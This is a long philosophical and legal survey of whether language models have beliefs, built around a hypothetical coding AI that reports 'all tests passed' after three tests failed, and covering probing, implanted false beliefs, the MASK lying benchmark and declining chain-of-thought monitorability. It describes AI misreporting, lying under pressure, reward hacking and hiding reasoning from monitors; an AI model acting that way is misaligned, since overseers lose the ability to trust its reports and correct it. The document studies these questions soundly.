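Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, argue that language models may have beliefs, desires and intentions, and base their argument on the meaning of what the models write. They begin by defending the opposing view, which they call bibliotechnism. On this view a model is like a library or a printing press, which passes on what people have written but has no attitudes of its own.

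If a page from a biography of Shakespeare blows into a photocopier, the name on the copy still refers to the poet, although nobody meant to copy it, because the copy gets its meaning from the original. New sentences can get their meaning in a similar way. If a simple program replaces the name in "Shakespeare was born in 1564" with another name from its data and prints "Plato was born in 1564", the result is false but meaningful, even if nobody had ever thought of it. Language models do something far more complicated, but they also take their words from human text, and their writing is intelligible because that text was.

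This explanation fails for names that a model invents. Lederman and Mahowald had GPT-4 pick a real historical figure, make up a new name for that person and describe them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but the name can't have inherited that reference from the training data if nobody there had used it for him. The failure is even clearer when a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names its parts and uses the names to describe it. No earlier text could have referred to those parts, because the picture didn't exist yet.

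Lederman and Mahowald consider whether the names get their reference from the intentions of the people who rated the model's answers during training, its makers, the person who wrote the prompt or the reader, and they find a counterexample to each suggestion. For instance, a random process might produce the same prompt without anyone intending anything by it, and the new name would still seem to refer to Robespierre. The counterexample for readers is a frog that croaks something like "rain" only on nights before rain. English speakers could learn about the weather from the frog, but it wouldn't be using the English word.

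On a standard theory, people introduce a new name by intending to use it for something. If language models have intentions, the same theory explains how a model could introduce the name "Marion Starlight". Interpretivism makes it easy to accept that models have intentions, because it counts a system as having attitudes if they explain its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald judge an explanation by whether its predictions are accurate, cover many different circumstances and are easy to derive. Supposing that an apple wants to reach the ground predicts very little, and so does supposing that Dennett's lectern has beliefs. But if we tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history and suppose that it believes us, we can easily predict that it will say that Lu reads French and holds office hours, which nobody could work out by hand from the model's weights.

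On the interpretivist view, a model has a belief if enough of its behaviour fits an explanation that attributes the belief to it. The model doesn't have to be conscious or store the belief in a particular part of its network. Lederman and Mahowald note that many philosophers attribute beliefs to fish, which few people consider superintelligent. They also accept that models sometimes make things up. If a model says without evidence that Lu teaches at Harvard, it may still be useful to attribute that belief to it, because we can then predict that it will say Lu's office is in Cambridge. But if the model contradicted itself about everything, such explanations would fail, and an interpretivist would have to say that it had no beliefs.

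The method is harder to apply to a single false report, such as "all tests passed", because habit explains it about as simply as concealment does. Lederman and Mahowald expect that some model behavior will need explanations that don't mention attitudes, just as we explain a person's slip of the tongue by biology rather than by what they wanted to say.

Their argument also depends on the claim that invented names refer, though they admit some sympathy for denying it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) go much further in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, holding that literal meaning requires certain intentions and that language models can't plausibly have them, so nothing the models write means anything. On this view, the coding system's report would be neither true nor false, even though the developers took it for a statement and relied on it.

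Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, offers a way to avoid both conclusions. He thinks a model's outputs get their meaning and truth from what its designers intended it to do. Wheeler and his son are both called Samuel and share an email account. When their bank's computer sends a message to "Samuel", nobody at the bank has either man in mind, but the name refers to one of them because of how the bank and its customers set up the system. Wheeler also gives the example of a thermostat that displays a temperature of 70.3 degrees. It has no intentions of its own, but it displays a truth because its makers designed it to.

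Lederman and Mahowald object to explanations of this kind. Two teams, they argue, might build the same model, one to measure how probable sentences are and the other to chat with people, and it would be odd if only the second team's model's words meant anything. Wheeler could accept this result, since he already holds that an accidental duplicate of a language model, never trained on anyone's writing, would not produce truths.

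If Wheeler is right, the tribunal can find that "all tests passed" was false without deciding whether the system has a mind, because its designers meant it to report test results. But that finding wouldn't show that the system knew the tests hadn't all passed. No one concludes that a broken thermostat knew the real temperature because it displayed the wrong one.

### Representations and dispositions

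Goldstein and Levinstein ask separately whether language models have internal representations of the world and whether they have stable dispositions to act. They think nearly every theory of belief involves some combination of the two.

Philosophers disagree about what makes an inner state a representation, so Goldstein and Levinstein check five conditions and argue that language models meet them all. An inner state may have to carry information about the world, affect what the system does, take part in sensible reasoning, have a structure that matches what it represents, or result from a process of selection, as eyes resulted from evolution.

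Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small language model that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The researchers never gave it the rules or showed it a board. They then trained probes, separate programs that read a network's activations, to predict whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong 1.7% of the time. Memorization alone could not explain the model's success. Every game begins with one of four moves, and when the researchers left all the games that began with one of them out of the training data, the model played those games just as well. When they altered the activations as if a black piece were white, Chalmers reports, the model's moves suited the altered board.

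On the second question, Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence suggestive but inconclusive. They consider coding agents the most striking case in favour. These agents divide a job into parts, write a plan, run tests and try something else when the plan fails. It is natural to describe this in terms of beliefs about the code and a desire to do what the user asked. But Goldstein and Levinstein mention three complications: the user sets the agent's goals, each session starts without memories of earlier ones, and training may have given the agent a patchwork of habits that depend on the wording of its instructions.

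The first two complications don't seem to be serious problems for the tribunal. Employees also get many of their goals from someone else, and a belief about a test log only has to last until the system writes its report. A related objection is that a model's weights don't change after training, so the model can't revise its beliefs given new evidence. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models do respond to new information within a conversation, and that people also forget many of the beliefs they form.

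They think instability may be the most serious threat. If small changes in wording lead a model to behave very differently, it is hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by various means. They suggest two replies. Each session may produce a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, so an agent playing chess on Tuesday need not share any of these with the one that wrote poetry on Monday. Or the model may have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and say different things to different people because it is lying to some of them.

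The second reply could protect almost any attribution from contrary evidence. If the coding system sometimes reports three failed tests and sometimes none, an investigator could always call the report of no failures a lie. To make that convincing, she would need to show that the system gives the false report when the truth would disappoint someone and the true one otherwise.

Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that representationalists have an easier task than interpretivists, because researchers have complete access to a model's inner workings but less behavioural evidence than they have about humans. The claim about behavioural evidence is doubtful for a coding system, because rerunning the system can produce far more of it than a court ever has about an employee.

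### Three projects of interpretation

Chalmers distinguishes three projects by the facts the interpreter starts from. Davidson's interpreter has only facts about behaviour, while Lewis's has all the physical facts about his subject, Karl. The third project, which AI has made possible, starts from facts about computation. For a neural network, these are its structure, weights and activations, its inputs and outputs, and relevant facts about its environment.

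For the coding system, an investigator following Davidson would study the session and further runs. One following Lewis could also use the electric currents in the chips. In the computational project, the choice of chips wouldn't matter, but every activation would, and so would whether the system works out its replies or looks them up, as Block's machine does. Lewis had called interpreting Karl an unrealistic task, since nobody could know that much about a person. Chalmers thinks the task is more realistic with AI systems, because we can know almost everything about what the algorithm does.

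He would like researchers to build a "thought log", a running list of a system's attitudes. For the coding system, part of it might read:

- Judgement (credence 0.95): three tests failed.
- Goal: the developers accept the work.
- Action: write "all tests passed".

A reliable log of an AI system's beliefs would greatly help the tribunal, but nobody can yet produce one. Even a complete record of the computation is not enough without a theory of which computational states amount to which beliefs. Chalmers finds two principles in most existing theories of representation. The first is that a state represents whatever it carries information about, and the second is that what it represents depends on how the system uses it. A pattern of activations that appears whenever tests fail satisfies the first principle. It satisfies the second if it also leads the system to repair or avoid the faulty code.

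One experiment shows how a state can satisfy such a principle only partly. Researchers altered a language model so that it completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, as if it had formed a false belief. But when the prompt began "Rome has a tower called", it didn't name the Eiffel Tower. A person who believed that the tower was in Rome would normally give both answers.

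Evidence about use comes partly from behaviour, so the computational project can't simply replace Davidson's. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* defends the general point.

If a model's answer to a question changes with the wording, Chalmers suggests treating this as what the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls in-between believing. A person may lack a definite belief but have something like one in certain contexts. The coding system might answer "three" to a direct question and still write, in a summary for managers, that everything works. A tribunal that found only this shouldn't report that the system simply knew or simply didn't know.

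### Quasi-belief and quasi-knowledge

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers proposes a way to discuss what models believe without first deciding whether they have minds. A system has a quasi-belief that p if its behaviour can be interpreted, under an appropriate scheme, as that of something that believes p. Interpretivists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers only stipulates the definition for his new term and leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are beliefs.

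Using the term "quasi-belief", a representationalist and an interpretivist can agree that the coding system quasi-believed that three tests had failed, while disagreeing about whether it really believed this. Quasi-beliefs can also explain behaviour. If the system quasi-believes that a function is faulty and quasi-desires working code, we can expect it to avoid the function. Chalmers accepts that models are inconsistent in some areas, but thinks enough of their behaviour is consistent for us to attribute many quasi-beliefs to them.

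The drawback is that quasi-beliefs are easy to have, or "cheap", as Chalmers puts it. A robot vacuum cleaner with a map quasi-believes that the flat has a certain shape. Congdon (2025) objects in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that this puts a language model in the same class as ELIZA, Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist. He also points out that a user can instantly reverse a model's quasi-beliefs by telling it to act as a villain, which makes them look more like predictions of what would fit the context than like psychological states.

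An interpreter has a reply to the second complaint. An actor asked to play a villain also starts saying the opposite of what he said before, and we conclude that he is playing a part, not that his beliefs have changed. If the model dropped the act in an emergency, or used accurate information to make its villain convincing, we could conclude that it was playing a part too. If none of its earlier conduct survived, its quasi-beliefs would have changed, but we could still ask what it quasi-believed before the instruction.

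Suppose a statute makes a company liable if its AI system knew that a report was false. We can say that a system quasi-knows a claim if the claim is true and the system's behaviour can be interpreted as that of something that knows it. Whether quasi-knowledge satisfies the statute depends first on what "knew" means in the statute. If the legislature defined "knew" to cover a system that reliably behaves as if it knows, quasi-knowledge is enough. The tribunal could then correctly find that the system knew, in the statutory sense, without taking a view of its inner states, but it would still have to establish how the system would have behaved.

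When a statute leaves "knew" undefined, quasi-knowledge is enough only if ordinary knowledge consists in being interpretable in this way. Interpretivists may accept that, while representationalists will say that the tribunal has not yet found what the statute requires. The tribunal might instead look at the purpose of the rule. Quasi-knowledge would suit a rule that encourages companies to pass on information their systems can supply. It would be much less suitable for a rule that punishes knowing wrongdoing because it deserves blame, since a robot vacuum cleaner can quasi-know that there is a chair in its way. A tribunal that relies on quasi-knowledge should therefore make that clear, so that readers don't think it found anything more.

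DeVita's *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* (May 2026) is also mainly concerned with what readers suppose. He objects that interpretivism attributes too many mental states. He says interpretivists infer that the chess computer Deep Blue knows how to play because we can describe it as knowing, when it may only be processing data about positions. DeVita thinks that our habit of attributing thoughts evolved for creatures with brains like ours and goes wrong when a chatbot triggers it. He also thinks that words such as "know" and "believe" suggest a whole psychology, and that theorists don't agree on what these words mean even for humans.

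Used against interpretivism, this argument assumes part of what is in dispute. Processing data about positions is incompatible with knowledge only if knowledge requires some other kind of process, which interpretivists deny. The worry about misunderstanding is stronger. Someone who reads in a newspaper that a tribunal found an AI system knew it was lying will probably imagine something like a dishonest employee, and the headline won't include Lederman and Mahowald's statement that belief doesn't require consciousness.

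DeVita calls explanations that use quasi-beliefs hollow, because they borrow psychology's vocabulary and may miss whatever complex states AI systems do have. He proposes "cognitive graphs" instead, which describe a system as taking a query, selecting from its information and producing an output. In a K-state, the counterpart of knowledge, it returns a single true answer. In a B-state, the counterpart of belief, it attaches a degree of certainty, and in a D-state, the counterpart of desire, it ranks possible outputs by some goal.

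Using the graphs, a tribunal could record that the system was able to produce the answer "three" from its log. But nobody asked the coding system how many tests had failed, and the sentence it produced was false. To decide whether it was in a K-state anyway, the tribunal would have to consider what it would have answered, which brings back the questions about dispositions. DeVita also says that a system must be interpretable as processing information in roughly the way a graph shows, so his proposal still requires interpretation, though it mostly describes it in different terms.

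### Which system had the belief

Each of these theories needs a subject whose behaviour or inner states we interpret. With a human witness, the subject is obvious, but "the AI system" could refer to the model (which may serve millions of people at once), a running copy of it, a single conversation, or a character that the model plays.

Chalmers argues that a user is talking to a thread, a series of processing steps each of which receives the history of the conversation from the one before. As Congdon explains, Chalmers rejects the model because its weights are only numbers that produce no replies until a computer runs them. He rejects the hardware because a data centre may send successive messages in one conversation to different machines, each of which also handles other people's conversations. A virtual copy of the model would survive such moves, but he rejects it too because a company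 can switch models during a conversation, and the user still seems to be talking to the same thing.

The choice matters when a system divides its work. Suppose the coding tool uses the same model in two conversations. In the first, the model runs the tests, reads the log and writes a summary that leaves out the failures. In the second, it receives only the summary and tells the developers that all tests passed.

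| Possible believer | Behaviour that counts as its own | Effect on the case |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Everything it does in any conversation, for any customer | Both conversations count, along with a great deal that has nothing to do with the tests |
| A copy running on particular machines | Whatever those machines process | Parts of either conversation may belong to another copy |
| A conversation | Everything from its first message to its last | One conversation received the log, and another wrote the report |
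| A character | What the model says and does in that role | Both conversations may count if the same character appears in each |

If each conversation is a separate believer, the one that wrote the report did not know about the failures. The one that read the log may have known, but it never addressed the developers. Chalmers compares such cases to the television series *Severance*, in which employees have one set of memories at work and another at home. We could say that an employee knows something at work but not at home, or that he knows it all along but can't always recall it. Likewise, someone who treats the model as the believer could say that it knew about the failures but couldn't access this knowledge when it wrote the report. A law might make the company answerable for the combined information in both conversations, but this would not show that either conversation knew everything.

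Whether the believer is the model or the conversation also affects what reruns can prove. If it is the model, each rerun is more behaviour by the same subject. If it is the conversation, a rerun from the moment before the report is a new conversation with the same past as the original. Its answers are evidence of what the original would have said, and very good evidence if the rerun uses the same model, history and settings. A rerun with an updated model might reveal little about the original, even if the company sells both under one name.

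Some philosophers doubt that conversations with AI involve any lasting subject. Jonathan Birch argued in 2025 that several models in different places may help produce one character in a single conversation, so no single mind corresponds to the character, which users project onto the text. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, defend the opposite view as plausible. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* answers Birch with the example of an online shopping cart. Many computers around the world may store and update it, but it is still a real cart that keeps its contents from one visit to the next. The comparison shows that scattered hardware doesn't rule out a lasting virtual thing. Whether such a thing has beliefs is a further question, since nobody thinks a shopping cart has any.

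Congdon would divide the conversation still further. Engineers could have two models take turns, each writing one token (a word or part of a word). He expects the text would still make sense, and infers that a thread lasts at most from one token to the next. An interpretivist need not agree, because a single token shows no pattern of belief, while the alternating pair might show a very clear one. A representationalist would find it harder to disagree with him, since the two models need not share any inner representation of the failures and might exchange only text.

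Treating a character as the believer creates a different risk. Suppose the company instructs the model to write as a cheerful assistant who never has bad news. An interpreter who considers only what the assistant says may conclude that it believes every test passed. But if the model avoids the faulty functions while writing these messages, an interpreter who considers the whole conversation has reason to think the model believes some tests failed. Similarly, an actor playing a man who thinks a gun is unloaded can still be careful where he points it.

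## Experiments comparing what models say, do and represent, 2024 to 2026

Researchers can ask a language model the same question a thousand times, give it reasons to lie, and read its activations while it answers. This lets them test whether its behaviour and its inner states support the same conclusion about what it believes. The result depends partly on how much behaviour counts. An interpretivist might consider only what the model actually wrote or did, or might include all its dispositions, as the case of the forgotten rabbit seemed to require. A representationalist will look for an inner state that has the right content and functions as a belief.

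### Reading a network's activations

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's activations. To build one for the coding system, investigators would collect several thousand sessions in which they knew whether the tests had failed. They would record the activations at the same point in each session and label them "failed" or "passed". Training then gives each activation a weight, so that the weighted sum is usually high for one label and low for the other. Finally, the investigators would try the probe on new sessions. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) compares probing to telling from a brain scan whether someone believes a claim, because the probe receives the activations but not the text that produced them.

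If the probe does well on new sessions, the activations contain information about the tests. The system may not use this information, because a probe can detect information that has no effect on what the system does.

In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of mismatch in a simple game. An agent had to cross a grid, pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. At each step, its text prompt included the whole grid and whether it had the key. Before the agent wrote any reasoning, probes decoded from its activations whether it had the key and whether the door was open, with 100% accuracy even on positions left out of their training. But the agent's moves often didn't reflect the information the probes decoded. In three cases, the model chose to move into a wall but, when asked separately, correctly answered that a wall blocked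 that direction.

The prompt had just stated the answer, which makes the perfect score on the key less impressive. Investigators of the coding system would face the same problem if a probe detected "three failures" in the activations just after the system received its log. The probe might have picked up only a trace of the log, which the system then ignored.

### Four conditions for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions that an inner state should meet before anyone calls it a belief. Each is a matter of degree:

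- Accuracy: what a probe reads from the state is mostly true, on subjects where we would expect the model to have true beliefs.
- Coherence: the readings are logically consistent, extend to combinations of sentences, and stay the same when someone rephrases a sentence.
- Uniformity: the same way of reading the state works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- Use: the model relies on the state, in the way one relies on a belief, to decide what to write.

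The accuracy condition is related to the principle of charity. If we explain a model's success by its beliefs, many of those beliefs should be true. But accuracy is not enough, because a probe can detect something that merely correlates with truth. An earlier team had trained probes on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences containing "not", accuracy on one set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even though they had trained the probes on other negated sentences.

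Coherence would rule out those probes, but properties other than truth can be coherent too. What most Westerners believe, for instance, may be nearly as consistent as what is true. The uniformity condition is mainly for our benefit, since we want to use probes on questions nobody knows the answer to. Some evidence suggests that models don't meet it. In one study, even positive and negative sentences about cities seemed to need different readings. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model that tracked truth piecemeal would still have beliefs in some sense.

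Researchers can test whether a model uses an internal state by altering that state and seeing what changes. Suppose a model advises someone to take an umbrella in the rain. If researchers push its activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, and it then recommends a newspaper instead, it was probably relying on that state. Such tests are harder to design when nobody knows what the model is trying to do, because an honest model and a deceptive one would both do better with true beliefs but would write different things.

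Use is the condition that matters most for the coding system. Investigators could alter the state that seems to record the failures, so that it records a pass, and see whether the system stops avoiding the faulty functions. If it does, the system was using that state, which is therefore more than a trace of the log. If they find no such state, only a representationalist has to doubt that the system had the belief. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that many accounts of belief don't require inner representations. They recommended looking inside models because those of 2024 offered so little behaviour to interpret, and the coding system offers much more.

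### Facts a model never states

The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58. When asked which company makes the Volvo B58, Google's language model Gemma 2 was by far most likely to answer "BMW", and in a thousand attempts it never answered "Volvo Buses". A probe on its activations nevertheless ranked "Volvo Buses" first.

The example comes from Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, who tested three models of seven to nine billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They collected a thousand answers to each question from each model, and added the correct one if it had not come up. They then paired every correct answer with every incorrect one, and measured the model's knowledge by the share of pairs in which the correct answer got the higher score. The bus question had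 two acceptable answers and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs:

| Source of the scores | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| How likely the model was to write the answer | 3 of 8 |
| How likely it was to say "True" when asked if the answer was correct | 5 of 8 |
| A probe on its activations | 8 of 8 |

Across all questions, the probe's score was on average 40% higher than the best score from the model's output probabilities. The gap was 57% for Gemma but 14% for Meta's Llama. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one although the model had never written it. The figure fell to 7.2% when Gekhman and colleagues also required that no other wording of the correct answer had come up and that the model gave the answer a probability below 1%.

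An interpretivist who had only Gemma's answers would say it believed that BMW made the bus. One who counted all its dispositions would also ask it to judge answers suggested by others. All three models were better at recognising correct answers than at producing them, so this interpretivist would credit them with more knowledge. For the bus, though, Gemma was exactly as likely to accept "BMW Group" as "Volvo Buses". Unless something else in its behaviour favoured one of them, the interpretivist would have to say it had no definite belief.

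For a representationalist, the state that the probe read is a good candidate for a belief, but the experiment did not establish that it is one. It did not test whether the model itself ever relied on that state. When Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to choose among the thousand answers, accuracy rose by 12% relative to the models' standard answers, but here the researchers were using the information, and the models may never have done so. The researchers also did not check whether the models knew related facts, for instance that the B58 carries passengers.

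Later work suggests that much of this knowledge may not be very well hidden. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a small model whether the conclusions of 1,200 arguments followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered YES every time, so it scored 50%. A probe on its activations was right in about 90% of cases. But the model's output probabilities also contained most of the information, since they favoured YES less strongly when a conclusion did not follow. Requiring a stronger preference for YES before counting an answer as YES raised the model's score to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. In a model about thirteen times larger, the probe added almost nothing to the information in the output probabilities.

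This experiment tested how a model judges arguments, whereas Gekhman and colleagues had tested recall of facts, such as who makes a bus, and had found a gap even between their probe and output probabilities. Still, it shows how misleading a model's actual answers can be. Someone who had only the small model's answers would think it believed that every conclusion followed, or that it had no opinion. Yet the model leaned towards YES less strongly when an argument was bad, which is a disposition, and the worked examples brought it out. They might have taught the model to judge arguments, but it ranked the arguments in much the same order before and after seeing them, so they probably revealed an ability it already had. In this experiment, the model's dispositions mostly agreed with its inner states but differed greatly from what it wrote.

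This gives a tribunal a reason to ask for the coding system's output probabilities as well as its transcript. If "three tests failed" was nearly as likely as "all tests passed" when the system wrote its report, but became unlikely when investigators removed the failures from the log, then the failures influenced the report even though it did not mention them.

### Facts implanted by training

Researchers can also deliberately give a model a false belief and then test how deeply the model holds it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, did this with 24 false claims. Some were believable, such as that the golfer Dustin Johnson had turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022, and others were absurd, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They tried to instil each claim in three ways, by writing prompts that presented it as convincingly as possible, by editing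 the network directly to replace one fact with another, and by training the model further on 40,000 invented documents written as if the claim were true.

One claim was that cakes bake best at 450°F rather than 350°F. Besides asking the model for the right temperature, the researchers had it write software for a smart oven, asked it about safety rules in commercial bakeries, and had it estimate what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. They also told it that someone had trained it on a falsehood and asked what it actually believed. In another test, a second model argued against the claim for four turns.

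Direct editing worked badly throughout. Prompting and training on the documents both produced models that used most of the false claims in practical tasks, and the two methods differed only when somebody challenged the model. Prompted models often abandoned the claim, while trained models usually maintained it and sometimes tried to persuade the challenger. The trained models were less likely to maintain the absurd claims. The one trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

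An interpretivist who saw only the oven software would attribute the same belief to the prompted model and the trained one, but anyone who counted all their dispositions would tell them apart. A model that drops a claim as soon as someone asks what it really believes looks more like an actor than a believer, although losing an argument does not prove that someone never held a belief, since people change their minds. The gravity model is harder to classify, and in-between believing seems the best description.

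The evidence from inside the models was less decisive than a representationalist would hope. Slocum and colleagues trained an ordinary truth probe on statements of general knowledge. It classed most of the implanted claims as true whether they came from a prompt or from documents, so it missed the difference that the challenges had revealed. They also trained a stricter probe to separate implanted falsehoods from truths. It flagged most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible of those implanted by documents. Even when this probe flagged a claim, that does not prove the model disbelieved it, because the invented documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have picked that up. A representationalist could be fairly confident about the plausible claims, where behaviour and both probes agree. For the rest, he would have to decide which probe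 to trust, and the behavioural tests are some of his best evidence for that.

Two studies from 2026 tested the limits of the method. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained models to accept whatever was stated in a marked part of the prompt. This worked better than prompting a model without this training, but the trained models still abandoned these claims when someone challenged them over several turns. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used about 56,000 documents to teach a model that reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, is compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find those flaws. This was meant to let the model learn to reward hack without starting to behave badly in other ways, but it did not prevent the other bad behaviour. Perhaps the model had learned to repeat the claim without the claim affecting much else.

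The coding system learned of the failed tests from text in its session, so its belief would be more like one produced by a prompt than one produced by training. If a developer had insisted that the tests were fine and the system had agreed, it could still have believed earlier that they had failed. However, nothing in its training contradicted the log, whereas the implanted claims conflicted with what the models had already learned. A fair test of how firmly it held the belief would therefore show similar systems true logs and measure how easily they give up the resulting beliefs.

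### Statements under pressure

A model seems to be lying if it says one thing when it has a reason to mislead and another when it has none. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests for this with 1,500 examples. Each puts a model in a situation that rewards a false statement, such as writing a press release for a company with something to hide. In separate conversations, the researchers ask the model about the same fact neutrally three times, and they add two indirect questions if the question has a yes-or-no answer. If the answers agree, the researchers treat them as the model's belief, and the benchmark records a lie when the model contradicts that belief under pressure. If the neutral answers conflict, the benchmark records no belief and therefore no lie.

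The researchers tested thirty models. Among ten leading models from early 2025, the share of examples with a lie ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Models trained with more computing power gave more accurate neutral answers but were not more honest. The researchers also asked GPT-4o afterwards, without the pressure, whether it had lied. Its answers matched the benchmark's verdict in 83.6% of the cases the benchmark had classed as clearly honest or lying. These rates come from old models in situations designed to produce lies, so they are weak evidence of how often a current coding system lies in its reports.

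An interpretivist who had only the press release would probably conclude that the model believed what it wrote. One who also had the model's answers to neutral questions would say that it believed one thing and wrote another, which is also the benchmark's conclusion. In effect, Ren and colleagues define belief in an interpretivist way, as consistency across a model's answers when it has no reason to lie. A representationalist would object that the benchmark's verdicts don't depend on what happens inside the model while it writes the press release, and would want to know whether the same state was active in both conversations. The neutral question might activate a state that the pressured conversation never does. The model could then have given the right answer in one setting and produced the false one in the other by habit, without going against a belief that was guiding it at the time.

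That objection is especially relevant to the coding system. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) reports that some of the benchmark's examples give the model the relevant facts in its instructions and then encourage it to tell the user something else. The benchmark asks no neutral questions for these examples, because the model has already been given the facts. This is sensible when the instructions are short and clear, but the tribunal still has to decide whether the coding system took in its log.

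Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a model's various answers reflect one belief. Like Dennett, they judged attributions of belief by how well these predict behaviour. They gave models medical records, transcripts of the party game Werewolf and descriptions of social science experiments. For each case they asked for sixteen outputs, including probability estimates, practical decisions and bets. They assumed that all sixteen depended on a single number, the model's degree of belief, which they inferred from some of the outputs and used to predict the others.

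With the most capable models, the predictions ordered cases correctly roughly 80% to 95% of the time. Weak models were much less predictable. The result supports an interpretivist who counts dispositions, because one belief makes sense of many different choices. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all this and still deny that the number represents a belief. A representationalist could say that they have found a pattern whose mechanism still has to be found.

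Their method also has to separate what an agent believes from what it values, which cannot be done from choices alone. It does this by fixing the scale of the inferred number so that the model's stated probabilities are, on average, accurate reports of its own beliefs. That is reasonable for a medical question that the model has no motive to answer falsely, but a tribunal could not do the same with a system it suspects of lying.

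In another part of the study, Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times and asked for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences in the reasoning the model had written. This is another reason to restart the coding system from just before its report, since rerunning the whole task might lead it to a different belief.

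### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text can look like the best evidence of what they knew. If the coding system had written "three tests failed, but the developers want this finished", few tribunals would look for more evidence. The written reasoning can also affect what a model does. When Okcu and colleagues gave their game-playing agent reasoning from a different decision, its move followed the new reasoning. Editing the agent's activations during the reasoning had much less effect.

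But written reasoning may still read like someone weighing up options after the agent has in effect chosen. Okcu and colleagues interrupted the agent at many points in its reasoning and made it choose a move immediately. Its preferred move typically settled about halfway through the reasoning. In the 753 decisions where the text announced a choice, the preference had almost always settled before the announcement, typically by more than 500 tokens.

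Written reasoning is also becoming less complete as a record. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported that several properties that let people keep track of AI systems are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected. One finding was that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, one model solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without any written working. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes.

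Models are also getting better at leaving things out of their reasoning when told to, though they still find this hard over very long texts. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treated their lack of control as a safeguard. By November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicted that written reasoning would become harder to rely on as models improve. It found that models that are better at predicting text can do more without writing anything down, and that some kinds of later training can increase models' control over what they write.

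This particularly weakens the inference that a system had not registered something because its reasoning doesn't mention it. Suppose investigators start with even odds that the coding system had registered the failures, and its reasoning never mentions them. If systems of this kind mention registered failures 95% of the time, the silence lowers the probability from 50% to about 5%. If they mention them only half the time, it falls only to about 33%. A tribunal would need to know which rate is closer to the truth for the system in question, and that rate might change with the next version.

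The institute's finding also matters more for some alleged beliefs than for others. Even older models could probably read "3 failed" in a log without writing anything down, because that doesn't take a long calculation. Working out that these failures would cost a customer money, or planning a report that would hide them, takes more steps. Until recently, a model might have had to write down some of those steps, and a tribunal could have looked for them in the transcript, but now a tribunal can't count on finding them there.

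This is most damaging for an interpretivist who relies on actual outputs, because written reasoning is some of the richest output a system produces. An interpretivist who counts dispositions can still rerun the system with different logs and tasks. A representationalist can look for the missing steps in the activations, but he will need to show that the system used what he finds.

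## A tribunal's finding that an AI system knew, 2020 to 2026

A tribunal could learn a good deal from tests like these about what an AI system had registered. But they help only if what the system knew is legally relevant, and the closest legal authorities usually concern what some person knew.

### Trades that programs made overnight

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal considered thirteen cryptocurrency trades that computer programs made with each other one night in April 2017. B2C2's software sold ether for bitcoin on Quoine's exchange, and normally calculated its prices from the other orders there. Maxime Boonen, the director who had designed almost all of the software, had also given it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, so that it would keep running if there were too few orders to calculate a price.

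A few days before the trades, Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update the program that fetched prices from other exchanges. Orders dwindled. The exchange's software then calculated that two customers could no longer cover their loans, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. That was Boonen's fallback price or very close to it, about 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine replied that the buyers had made a fundamental mistake about the price and that B2C2 had known this or ought to have known it. But nobody at B2C2 learned of the trades until after the programs had made them.

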